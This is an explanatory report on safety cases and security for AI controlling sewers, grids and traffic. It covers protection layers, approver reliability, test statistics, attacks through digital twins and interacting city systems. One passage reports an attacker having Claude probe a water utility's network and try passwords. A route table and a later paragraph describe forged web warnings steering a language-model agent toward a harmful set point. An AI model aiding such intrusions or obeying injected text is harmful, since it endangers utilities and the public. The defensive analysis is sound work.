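$$0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001 \text{ per year},$$

or about one accident in 1,000 years. The shared sensor then accounts for 99% of the risk, so a second gauge would do far more good than a better AI model.

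Shared software causes the same problem. If one server runs both the approval step and the envelope, a fault in that server can disable both, so the analyst should count them as one layer. IEC 61511 also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. An envelope programmed into the ordinary controller would therefore count as failing one time in 10, which reduces the 100,000 years to 10,000. To claim a failure rate of one in 100, engineers have to build the envelope as a safety system.

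### When a person counts as a safeguard

According to BSI's draft scope, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but the standard doesn't cover the related human factors in detail. Practice in the process industry is stricter about this than most descriptions of "human in the loop". An analyst normally counts a person as a layer only under these conditions:

- the person learns of the problem from something the original fault hasn't affected;
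- there is enough time to understand the problem and act;
- the correct response is written down, and the person has practised it;
- the person has the means and the authority to stop the action;
- the organisation tests all this and keeps records.

Even then, analysts commonly assume a failure rate of one in 10 and rarely a lower one. An operator who has 2.4 minutes per proposal and sees only the twin's display doesn't meet the first condition and may not meet the second.

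In the air traffic experiment described earlier, participants accepted 27% of the wrong advice. If approval failed that often in the example, the accident rate would rise less than threefold, to one accident in 37,000 years, whereas a display that shares the AI's faulty data raises it tenfold. Giving approvers an independent reading is therefore more urgent than training them to be more careful.

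A utility can test a claim that its operators miss at most one error in 10 by planting errors for them to find. The operators would have to catch 29 in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence. BSI's draft scope for the software part of IEC 61508 includes the human-computer interface in safety-related software, so a utility that relies on approval as a safeguard should hold the approval screen to the same standard as the rest of the safety system.

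The more cautious choice is to meet the safety target without relying on the approver. In the example, this would require a shutdown that fails only one time in 1,000. Approval would still catch errors, but the safety calculation would not depend on how alert the approver was.

### What clean tests prove

A series of tests without a failure sets an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose each use fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5%, such a clean series would be surprising, so the highest plausible $p$ satisfies

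$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Mylonas and colleagues found no broken rules in 1,416 runs of their Greek grid twin, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,416, or 0.21%. A control room with 1,000 requests a day could therefore still have about two failures a day, although the tests give no reason to expect that many.

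The runs also weren't fully independent, because each of the 118 tasks ran 12 times. If the repetitions added no information, $n$ would be 118 and the limit 2.5%, or 25 failures a day. The right limit is somewhere between 0.21% and 2.5%. For the approval rule, the limit must be higher than 0.21%, because only runs with an action that needs approval can test that rule.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If a system in continuous use has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ takes about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. The table gives the number of failure-free tests or hours that would support each safety integrity level at that confidence.

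| Level | Fails when needed, less than | Clean tests | Dangerous failures in continuous use, fewer than | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 per million hours | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million (34,000 years) |

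Demonstrating even the lowest safety level for continuous use takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, of operation without failure at one site. If a single failure occurs, the required total rises to about 474,000 hours. A utility could instead run the same software at 34 pumping stations for one year, but these would not be 34 independent tests because one storm would hit all the stations at once.

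Simulation can produce 300,000 hours in much less time, but the resulting limit is valid only for the simulated system. Any statistical limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events more often than they occur in reality. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tests involve storms, and the AI fails five of those but none of the calm-weather tests. If storms account for 1% of real decisions, the overall failure rate is about 0.01%, but an operator who relies on the AI during storms needs to know the 1% failure rate for storms.

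What the tests count as a failure also matters. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it stops for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it. These measures are more useful for a safety analysis than average accuracy, because a model with 99% accuracy can still fail in the cases that cause accidents.

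### Relying on simple parts

These numbers are the main reason to make safety depend on simple parts. If an AI reads 13 gauges and each can show only ten different values, there are ten trillion possible combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. A float switch has one input and one threshold, so an engineer can inspect the whole device. If the switch passes 300 realistic tests without a failure, the results support a failure rate below one in 100.

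Engineers can also read the code that checks an approval token. The Greek tests are good evidence mostly because their results match what the design should do. Engineers have no comparable design to read for the language model itself.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes the same argument for cars. Its safety case allows for an AI component that fails without warning, and relies on a separate monitor to detect the failure and bring the car to a safe state. This works only if the monitor is independent of the AI component. TR 5469 permits monitors that use AI, but engineers then have to justify their independence, because two networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake.

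A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the invented basin, the top claim might be that AI control will cause at most one overflow in 100,000 years, with these pumps and this software version. Smaller claims support it:

- The engineers have found the important hazards. The evidence is the STPA and a review by people who didn't take part in it.
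- The envelope blocks at least 99 dangerous settings in 100. The evidence is an inspection of its code and 300 clean tests with varied settings.
- The float switch works independently of the AI and the main gauge. The evidence is the wiring diagram, together with tests in which technicians disconnect the gauge.
- The AI proposes at most one dangerous setting a year. The evidence is the log of proposals that the envelope or the approver rejected.

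Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each part. The claim about the AI is the weakest here because, under the 3/n rule, supporting it takes three years without a dangerous proposal. If the AI makes one such proposal a week, the top claim weakens to one overflow in about 1,900 years. Even experts can get calculations like this badly wrong, as happened with the Maeslant barrier.

The envelope and the float switch protect only against the hazards they were built for, so the AI can still give harmful advice within its limits. It might keep every basin below its maximum level but wear out the pumps, waste electricity or send the permitted overflows to the same stretch of river every time. Stewart and colleagues describe a subtler problem that could arise in software that manages power cuts. If dispatchers repeatedly change the AI's recommendations, it may learn to put rural areas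 last. Limits on voltage or current would not prevent this, and an approver who looked at one repair at a time would not notice it.

No physical limit protects against bad advice in, for example, a ten-year bridge repair plan, so the evidence has to come from outcomes, such as waiting times by district, energy use, or how inspectors later rate the bridges that the AI ranked last. This evidence takes years to collect and is rarely conclusive. Whoever writes a safety case that covers only accidents should state plainly that it doesn't show the advice is good.

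### Evidence in stages

A utility can collect evidence in stages, starting with those that expose the public to little risk. Replay, simulation and hardware tests can come before the AI has any contact with the control room. Stewart and colleagues recommend running the AI beside the operators for some months, then letting it propose actions for approval, and only after that automating specific functions.

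| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Bad decisions in real storms | What would have happened after a different decision |
| Simulation | Responses to rare storms and combined faults | Errors in the simulation |
| Hardware tests with a simulated basin | Delays and faults in real controllers | Unexpected behaviour of the real sewer |
| Silent running beside operators | Bad live data and missed conditions | How operators respond to the advice |
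| Advice with human approval | Whether operators catch errors | What happens when nobody checks |
| Limited execution | Effects of the AI's own actions | Rare events that haven't happened yet |

The utility should replay storms that the developers didn't have during training. Otherwise the model may simply have learned the right answers to those storms.

Simulation results need a safety margin. Stewart and colleagues write that inaccuracies in simulated training data can add up to about 10%. In the basin storm described earlier, full pumping kept the peak at 3.95 metres, just below the 4.0-metre limit. With 10% more inflow, the level would reach about 4.09 metres. A test that the AI passes by 5 cm in simulation therefore doesn't show that the real basin is safe.

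TR 5469 advises running the same scenarios with a model of the controller, then its real software, then its real hardware. If a result changes when the real controller replaces the simulated one, engineers know to look for the cause in the differences between the two. Physical tests can also expose delays in feedback loops, which are difficult to simulate.

The length of a stage should depend on the events that occur during it. Six dry months of silent running provide little evidence of how the AI performs in storms, so a sewer utility might require ten storms above a certain size before the AI moves to the next stage. The utility should set this condition before the stage begins, along with the results that would send the AI back a stage. Otherwise there will be pressure to explain away a failure in the stage's final week.

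Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a function could become automatic once 99% of the AI's recommendations were correct in the pilot. That test is too weak for anything dangerous. If the AI produces a new pumping schedule every hour, a 1% error rate means one wrong schedule about every four days, and the rate doesn't distinguish a harmless error from one that empties a basin onto a street. A better test would combine a general accuracy target with a much stricter limit on dangerous proposals.

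They also suggest that simple rule-based checks on the AI's output could be relaxed as trust increases, although they consider them a good safety net. Leaving the checks in place would be safer. A rule-based check uses few resources, and removing one that stops 99% of dangerous settings makes accidents 100 times as frequent. A long record without accidents may be due to the check rather than the AI.

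### When to assess the system again

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or revalidating a model periodically, perhaps every year, and after major system changes. If a new solar farm connects to the grid, for instance, the forecasting model has to take it into account. The tests to repeat depend on what changed:

- After a new AI model, retraining or a change to its written instructions, the utility should repeat the replay and simulation, followed by a period of silent running. Even synonyms in the instructions affected the drainage agents described earlier.
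- After a change to the twin, engineers should compare its predictions with recent measurements and rerun the plans that came closest to a limit.
- After replacing a pump, gauge or controller, they should recalculate the envelope, repeat the hardware tests and check that the safeguards still don't share a sensor.
- After a change to the approval screen or to staffing, the utility should measure again how many planted errors operators catch.

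If only the AI changes, the evidence for the envelope and the float switch remains valid. The utility would still have to test the new model's advice and check that the new model doesn't propose dangerous settings more often than the old one.

Some changes are unplanned. Pumps wear and neighbourhoods grow. A supplier may also update a cloud model overnight, so the contract should require notice of every new version. The envelope's log can also reveal a change. If the safety case assumes one dangerous proposal a year, four or more in a year would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If that happens, the utility should restrict the AI to giving advice until engineers have found the cause.

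## How could an attacker reach physical equipment through the twin?

An attacker could send commands through a twin that can write to the control system, or falsify what the twin shows so that an operator gives the wrong command. Falsifying the display works even if the twin has no connection back to the equipment. US advisories and incident reports from 2026 describe many attacks on industrial controllers, but none of those cited here describes an attack through a twin or an operator's own AI.

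The safety calculations so far treated faults as chance events, but attacks are deliberate. In the protection-layer example, the approver and the envelope both use the same gauge, so an attacker who falsifies it defeats both and leaves only the shutdown. The attacker can also choose to do this on the night of a storm.

### The attacks of 2026

The best-documented campaign appears in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US government bodies. A group linked to Iran has disrupted PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March 2026, starting with controllers reachable from the internet. The attackers copied the controllers' project files, which contain their programs and settings, then altered or deleted parts of them and changed the data on operators'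 screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program still did its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a similar description from Kurt Gaudette of Dragos. Dragos sells industrial security, so it benefits when utilities worry about such attacks, but the government agencies report the same thing.

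A second wave began on 27 July. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert published three days later, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states. The attackers changed controllers' network addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Stanciuc (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, reports that more than 30 systems were affected in Minnesota alone. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The alert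 doesn't name the attackers, but Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water*, reports that groups linked to Iran are suspected.

The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from August, warns of AI-written attack scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies describe this activity as reconnaissance and preparation, and report no damage from it. They also say that AI greatly reduces the skill and time such attacks require.

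Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown attacker who was already in the office network had Anthropic's Claude explore it. Claude found a server that passes data from the control system to the office network, identified it as a possible way in, and tried many passwords, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

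Dragos concludes that utilities need more monitoring of their industrial networks, but it sells such monitoring. Its account is therefore more convincing where it plays down the threat, as when it says that the AI contributed no new techniques against industrial equipment. However, that judgement rests on intrusions that ended in February 2026, and AI models have improved since. The Monterrey server also collected control-system data and made it available elsewhere, which many twins depend on a server to do, so a twin's server would probably attract the same kind of attention.

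### Approving from a false display

Suppose the invented storage tunnel has a capacity of 50,000 m³ and holds 40,000 m³, but an attacker has altered the readings so that the twin shows 20,000 m³. Sewage arrives at 1 m³ per second. The AI proposes to stop the pumps for four hours while electricity is expensive, which would add 14,400 m³. The twin shows the volume peaking at a safe 34,400 m³. The real volume would reach 54,400 m³, so 4,400 m³ would spill.

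The operator may have checked this plan carefully. It fits the data on the screen and passes a simulation in the twin. The approval token is valid and the audit record is complete. Taking fresh readings just before the pumps stop doesn't help either, because those readings are also false.

In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (IR 8356, 2025), NIST warns that an attacker who controls a twin could change the displayed status of a machine so that the operator damages it, or could operate the machine remotely while the display hides what is happening. NIST explains that a twin makes this easier because it brings together data from many scattered sensors, which would be hard to take over one by one. A single break-in to the twin's database could falsify the readings of 100 gauges without interfering with each device.

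Which safeguards still work depends on where the data becomes false:

- If only the operator's screen is false, the governance layer and the PLC still have the true level, and either can refuse the command.
- If the twin's database is false, the governance layer fails too. The PLC still reads the gauge directly and can restart the pumps at a fixed level.
- If the attacker has rewritten the PLC's program, as happened in 2026, its limits and alarms may also fail. A float switch wired directly to the pump motors still works.

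A programmable safety controller is less well protected than that float switch because it runs software that an attacker may be able to change. The NSA's list of targeted models includes Siemens safety controllers.

The approver therefore needs a reading from a gauge that isn't connected to the twin. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including voltage readings and their own senses. Sending someone to look into the tunnel is slow, but there is time for it before a planned four-hour pump stop.

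### Checking readings against physical laws

Software can also test whether the readings are physically possible. In the tunnel, the change in stored volume should equal the inflow minus the outflow, so the software calculates the difference

$$r = \Delta V_{\text{measured}} - (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

and raises an alarm if $r$ is larger than normal measurement error. If the pumps stop and the level reading is frozen, $r$ reaches −600 m³ after ten minutes, because the water should have risen by 12 cm. The check would also catch a sudden drop from 40,000 to 20,000 m³. With the pumps at their maximum of 3 m³ per second, the tunnel needs almost three hours to lose that much.

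A constant error is harder to detect. Once the display is 20,000 m³ too low, it still rises and falls by the right amounts, so $r$ stays near zero. A false reading can drift slowly to that error without triggering an alarm. If the check tolerates an error of 5% of the inflow, or 0.05 m³ per second, this could take 4.6 days. The software should therefore also add up $r$ over several days, and staff should compare the level with a separate gauge more often than every 4.6 days.

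The check also fails if the attacker can alter the flow readings to match the false level. At least one input should come from a source the attacker is unlikely to control as well, such as the pumps' electricity meter.

NIST suggests building more than one twin independently and comparing their outputs. This would help if someone had tampered with one of the models. But if both twins use the same false gauge, their outputs will be wrong in the same way, so a second gauge would probably help more against this threat than a second twin.

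### The other routes

The table summarises the main routes. It assumes that the attacker has used only the route in that row.

| Route | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified measurements | The twin's forecast, the simulation check and approval based on them | Independent gauges, hard-wired float switch |
| Corrupted training or configuration data | The AI's advice or the twin's predictions | Limits stored outside the twin, comparison with measured results |
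| Hostile text read by a language model | Written instructions to the model | Permitted-tool list, approval outside the model, physical limits |
| Stolen operator account | The approval step | A second approver, limits the operator can't change |
| Supplier's cloud connection | Anything the supplier can change remotely | Local limits and local fallback |
| Theft of the twin | Secrecy about the network | All physical safeguards, if they don't depend on secrecy |

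An attacker could corrupt configuration data with something as simple as a false pump capacity. As with the unnoticed pump wear described earlier, the screen would then show more time for approval than there is. Corrupted training data is harder to find, because the model may give bad advice only in rare conditions that the tests didn't include.

Digital signatures protect such files from later changes. The supplier uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the model, and the utility's server rejects any model whose fingerprint doesn't match. NIST proposes publishing fingerprints of twin definitions, possibly on a blockchain, or keeping identical copies in separate places such as offline backups. An offline copy is simpler and probably sufficient for a single utility. Newer gauges may be able to sign their readings too, which would expose changes made in the database. But a signature shows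 only that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, so it can't detect training data that was already corrupt or a gauge that someone had tampered with. Backups have the same weakness, so the FBI and its partners advise checking them for malicious logic before restoring them.

Hostile text is a risk for systems like the Chinese drainage agents, which read rain warnings from the web. A forged warning could lead the model to propose a harmful set point. The governance layer would block a tool that isn't on its list, but it would accept a harmful set point within the permitted range. An approver might also find the model's explanation convincing, so the approval screen should link to the original warning on the weather service's site. NIST's list of new security problems doesn't include this one, perhaps because Voas, Mell and colleagues published the first draft in April 2021, before such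 agents were common.

An attacker who steals an operator's account can approve actions as that operator. The Greek system ties each token to one user and session, but that doesn't help if the attacker controls the session. A physical security key makes the account harder to steal, and serious actions can require approval from a second person at another workstation.

An AI agent needs its own account. If it shares an operator's account, staff can't tell from the log which of them acted, and anyone who steals the agent's credentials can do everything the operator can. A separate account can let the agent submit proposals but not approve them, and the utility can disable it without locking out staff. Separate accounts also make attacks easier to detect. The NSA and its partners recommend looking for write commands outside planned change periods and for connection patterns that suggest an automated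 script. An AI that adjusts pumps at 3 a.m. would match both descriptions. If it uses a known account and address, the monitoring software can learn its normal behaviour, so staff don't have to switch off the alarms.

Supplier connections can turn one break-in into many. The FBI's July alert notes that third parties had given several victims similar network set-ups, which may let attackers reuse a successful attack. A twin platform that serves several cities could have the same problem. CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features. The supplier's account should not be able to change the approval rules or the limits in the PLC.

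Finally, a stolen twin gives an attacker a plan of the system. In the campaign linked to Iran, the attackers copied project files before changing them. Each file describes one controller, but a twin may describe the whole network and show which failure would do the most damage. CISA and its partners add that a model may retain its training measurements in statistical form, so the model needs protection as well as the database.

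Some of this information may get out legally. In an undated notice, the EPA warns water utilities about public records requests from AI service providers, one of which asked for all SCADA logs for 2026. The EPA doesn't accuse the companies of bad intentions, but says that data pooled from many utilities could reveal weaknesses. This concern conflicts to some extent with the case for letting residents examine a twin's decisions. A reasonable compromise is to publish objectives, outcomes and costs after the event, and to share detailed logs and network layouts only with vetted reviewers. A utility can't replace its sewers if their layout leaks, so its safeguards have to work even against an attacker who has the layout.

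### Zones and one-way connections

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Operators who follow it divide a system into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between zones). They give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against attackers who have the same skills and extensive resources.

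In a sewer system, the pumps and PLCs could form one zone, SCADA a second, and the twin and governance layer a third. The language model, office computers and supplier's cloud would be outside all three. A conduit from SCADA to the twin carries readings. If the twin may act, a conduit in the other direction carries only set points, so an attacker in the twin can't use it to replace a PLC's program. But a harmful set point in a valid format can still pass, so the PLC needs its own limits.

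The NSA and its partners recommend a buffer network between office and control systems. The control side leaves a copy of its data on a server in the buffer, and the office side reads the copy, so neither connects directly to the other. The NSA and its partners also recommend one-way gateways for data archives where appropriate. These may have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can make them carry a command back. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network, but over an ordinary connection this gives weaker protection than a one-way gateway, because the connection also carries replies and its security depends on correct firewall settings.

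A one-way gateway protects the equipment from the twin, but it still passes false readings to the twin and doesn't stop an attacker from stealing data on the receiving side. An attacker can also still reach the equipment through an operator who acts on the twin's advice.

For many utilities, basic measures should come before AI-specific ones. The attacks on US water systems used controllers that were reachable from the internet, and the FBI's first recommendation is to disconnect them. Some controllers also have a physical switch that, in the "run" position, blocks remote changes to the program. Staff must check the program before they turn the switch to "run", because it also locks in any malicious changes already there. The switch normally still allows remote changes to set points, so it doesn't prevent AI control within limits.

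### What separation costs

A twin that can't write to equipment can't act quickly, because a person has to enter each setting. If the AI sets seven pumps every ten minutes and each setting takes half a minute to enter, an operator would spend 21 minutes of every hour copying numbers, and would sometimes copy one wrongly. An hourly schedule like Gothenburg's takes a few minutes to enter, so separation has little drawback there. But separation removes most of the benefit of a controller that has to respond within minutes.

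A compromise is to allow a narrow connection back. A small program in the control zone could accept only a signed message with a pump number, a set point between 1.0 and 3.0 metres and an expiry time. An attacker who took over the twin could then misuse set points within that range, but couldn't reprogram anything.

Even with these limits, an attacker could cause more harm than the earlier estimate of 600 m³ for one wrong command. That estimate assumed that a monitor would reverse a change of 0.5 m³ per second within 20 minutes. If the attacker also deceives the monitor and keeps renewing the command for eight hours, the misdirected volume is 0.5 × 28,800 = 14,400 m³. The narrow connection is therefore reasonable for pumps only if the monitor has its own gauge, or if the PLC limits how long the AI can keep a setting away from normal. For overflow gates and grid switches, where one command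 can do serious harm, it is safer to accept the delay of having a person check an independent reading and then enter the command.

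## What happens when several automated systems act on the same city?

Two systems can each stay within their approved limits and still cause harm together, because the people who set the limits for one usually assumed that the other wouldn't change anything. Separating systems for security can make this worse, since it also keeps one operator from learning what the other's software is doing.

Take an invented junction where a cross-street meets a main road. With continuous green, 1,800 vehicles an hour could leave the cross-street. It has green 35% of the time, so its capacity is 1,800 × 0.35 = 630 vehicles an hour, and 500 arrive. Then, one hot afternoon:

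1. The local grid runs short of capacity. The grid controller switches off equipment that its operators have listed as able to wait for up to two hours, including the cross-street's vehicle detectors.
2. Without detectors, the signals fall back to fixed timings and give some green to empty lanes. Capacity falls by 15%, to about 535 vehicles an hour, which is still enough.
3. A football match ends and the main road fills up. The traffic controller cuts the cross-street's share of green to 30%, the lowest its limits allow. It calculates a capacity of 1,800 × 0.30 = 540, which would also be enough.
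4. The real capacity is 540 × 0.85 = 459, so the queue grows by 41 vehicles an hour. After two hours, 82 vehicles form a line about 570 metres long, past the entrance to a fire station.

Neither action alone would have caused a queue. Operators in the traffic control room can't see the queue either, because the detectors that would measure it are off. An approver in either control room would have had good reason to accept the proposal, and both audit records would show that the software followed its rules.

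Both systems drew on the same spare capacity. The street could lose about 20% of its capacity before a queue formed, and each system was allowed to take about 15%. A cap of 10% each would leave 630 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 510 vehicles an hour, enough to avoid a queue. But if a third system could also take 10%, for instance by closing a lane for roadworks, capacity would fall to 459 again. Three systems would need caps of about 7% each. Adding a system therefore means recalculating the limits of the existing ones, including those that belong to another agency.

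### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

AI did not cause the blackout. PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, which produced *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026). Exponent attributed the outage to moisture, contamination and contact between an insulating board and a circuit breaker arm, according to KTVU's *PG&E: Multiple factors led to massive San Francisco outage*. PG&E detected the fire at 1:04 p.m. but didn't notify the fire department until 2:30 p.m., according to ABC7 News' *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*. The aggregator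 Particle News reports that executives blamed an AI tool for wrong estimates of when power would return, which would have misled customers but not prolonged the outage.

Waymo's automation did add to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. These requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had coped fairly well early on, but that the requests overloaded staff as the outage continued into the evening.

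*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and more than 60 cars that people had to move by hand. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stoppages, and one car can stop several times. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

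It is unclear how much of the congestion the cars caused, since the dark traffic signals would have caused long queues even without them. Waymo told the state regulator that some stoppages come from ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, said in its own filing that the city's records don't fully show the effect on emergency response.

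Waymo's confirmation check is a kind of approval step, and it failed because one event triggered a surge of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 staff each answer one request a minute. They can easily handle a normal day's five requests a minute. If a blackout brings 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait half an hour for an answer. An expert quoted in Fortune called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software flaw, which is consistent with staff being overwhelmed by requests.

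Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request a human check at each dark traffic signal. This is sensible because the same rule applies at every such junction. However, it removes a human check in unusual conditions, and in its account Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings relied on one. The company also declined to tell supervisors how many remote staff it has per car. The city would need that figure to judge the risk of another backlog.

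### AgentGov-SC: a framework for the space between systems

The cars in San Francisco stalled, but other systems might react to each other and make things worse. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*, propose a framework for such cases called AgentGov-SC, partly because they find that EU law gives residents few ways to get an explanation. It has 25 measures in three layers:

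- The agent layer covers a single system. Its measures enforce limits while the system runs, detect changes in its behaviour and keep logs.
- The orchestration layer covers effects between systems and has 12 of the 25 measures. Agencies declare which systems may affect which others, assess the joint risks and oversee incidents together.
- The city layer deals with residents. It includes a public register of AI systems, checks on whether harm falls mostly on certain groups, and a way to contest an outcome that several agencies contributed to.

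The controls increase with the system's autonomy and its possible effect on the public.

| Level | What the AI does | Agent layer | Orchestration layer | City layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Recommends, and a person authorises | Full | Off | Off |
| G2 | Carries out bounded tasks under human review | Full | Off | Off |
| G3 | Makes operating decisions in a defined area | Full | Basic | Off |
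| G4 | Runs critical infrastructure, and people can override it | Full | Full | Basic |
| G5 | Forms part of a citywide network of agents from several agencies | Full | Full | Full |

A system reaches G4 if its failure would directly endanger people or essential services and its operation creates dependencies between organisations. The scale is weakest at the bottom. In the junction example, both controllers could have been G1 systems whose advice a person approved. The orchestration layer would then have been off, and the queue would have been just as long.

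AgentGov-SC also has five rules for conflicting obligations:

- Where record-keeping conflicts with privacy, log only what an investigation needs and restrict access.
- Where a duty to delete data conflicts with a duty to keep it, use pseudonyms and set time limits.
- Where several laws require overlapping assessments, do one assessment that serves them all.
- Where reporting deadlines differ, such as 24 hours under EU cybersecurity law and 72 under data protection law, meet the shortest and keep one shared record.
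- Where transparency conflicts with trade secrets, publish a limited version and give regulators and auditors the rest.

These rules are useful for compliance staff, but they don't determine whether the grid or the traffic signals should get scarce power.

### The Dubai corridor scenario

Butt and colleagues apply the framework to a hypothetical afternoon on Dubai's E11 road. The temperature is above 48°C, a metro closure has sent about 15,000 commuters onto the road, and a cable fault has hit a substation. Three agencies run separate AI systems for electricity, traffic signals and police cameras.

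| Minutes | What happens | What AgentGov-SC would add |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The grid system cuts power to signal controllers | A block on the cut until the orchestration layer clears it |
| 10–15 | Signals degrade, and the traffic system gives the main road more green, which pushes congestion into residential streets | Notice of the degraded signals and a warning that the two problems are linked |
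| 25 | Cameras detect more violations and queue fines | A check on where fines concentrate, with human review |
| 30–45 | The problems reinforce each other, and each control room sees only its own part | Joint oversight by all three agencies |
| 60 | A driver gets a fine for a violation that the congestion caused | A way to contest it across the agencies |

Twelve measures and three of the five rules apply. By contrast, only three agent-layer measures apply to a voltage fluctuation that affects one operator overnight.

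The analysis is theoretical, and no city has tested the framework. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the scenario to illustrate their own categories, so it shows that the framework is coherent but not that it works. They also had no evidence that Dubai's grid software would treat traffic signals as a load it can cut.

If the block at minute five worked, most of the later events wouldn't happen. The other measures matter mainly if someone approves the power cut or the block fails. Much of the benefit therefore comes from recording that the signals depend on that power supply. This takes fairly little work, and a city could do it without adopting the rest of the framework.

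### Practical coordination

The grid controller could have prevented the queue at the invented junction by sending a short notice before it switched off the detectors, stating which equipment would lose power, when, and for how long. The traffic controller would then have lowered the cross-street's share of green time only to 33%, which leaves a capacity of about 505. Ten systems need 45 links to notify each other directly, but only ten links to connect to a shared notice board.

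Sending a notice isn't enough if the other system acts before reading it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated AI assistants that each served one person but shared an order or booking. One person made a special request. In cases where an assistant completed the order or booking, it had been sent the request 94–99% of the time but had it in view only 47–67% of the time. When failed cases were rerun with a check that blocked the final step until the assistant had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a rerun without the check. A governance layer could similarly hold each planned action until the software has processed all current notices. In a grid emergency, however, the controller should act at once and send the notice at the same time.

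Sharing information can also make systems react alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups whose agents all received the same random number did worse than groups whose agents received different ones. If 1,000 cars with the same navigation software receive a notice that a parallel street is free, they may all take that street. The notice should therefore assign the space to only some of them, for example 200.

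Agencies also need priority rules before an emergency. For instance, signals near a fire station might rank above office cooling but below a hospital. Butt and colleagues rightly call such choices political, so the city council should make them. Engineers can then remove equipment such as the detectors from the list of loads that can wait.

Planned actions should go through a joint simulation, because each agency's twin normally treats the other systems as fixed. The agencies don't have to merge their twins to do this. If the grid twin sends the 15% loss of capacity to the traffic twin, the traffic twin can calculate the 459 and reject the plan.

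Someone on duty must also have the authority to pause any of the systems. Butt and colleagues note that Dubai has a multi-agency committee, but it meets only quarterly, and their cascade takes 90 minutes. Pausing a system should switch it to its fallback, and the order in which systems are paused matters. If the duty officer pauses only the traffic controller, the cross-street regains its 35% of green time, but the 82 cars take about 2.3 hours to clear. If the detectors are also back on, the cars clear in 38 minutes.

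Finally, investigators need to be able to link the systems' logs. Each notice should have a number that every system records with the actions it takes in response. The systems' clocks must also agree. If the traffic controller's clock is five minutes slow, its log may show that it acted before a power cut when it actually acted afterwards and failed to take the cut into account.

### What teams of AI agents suggest

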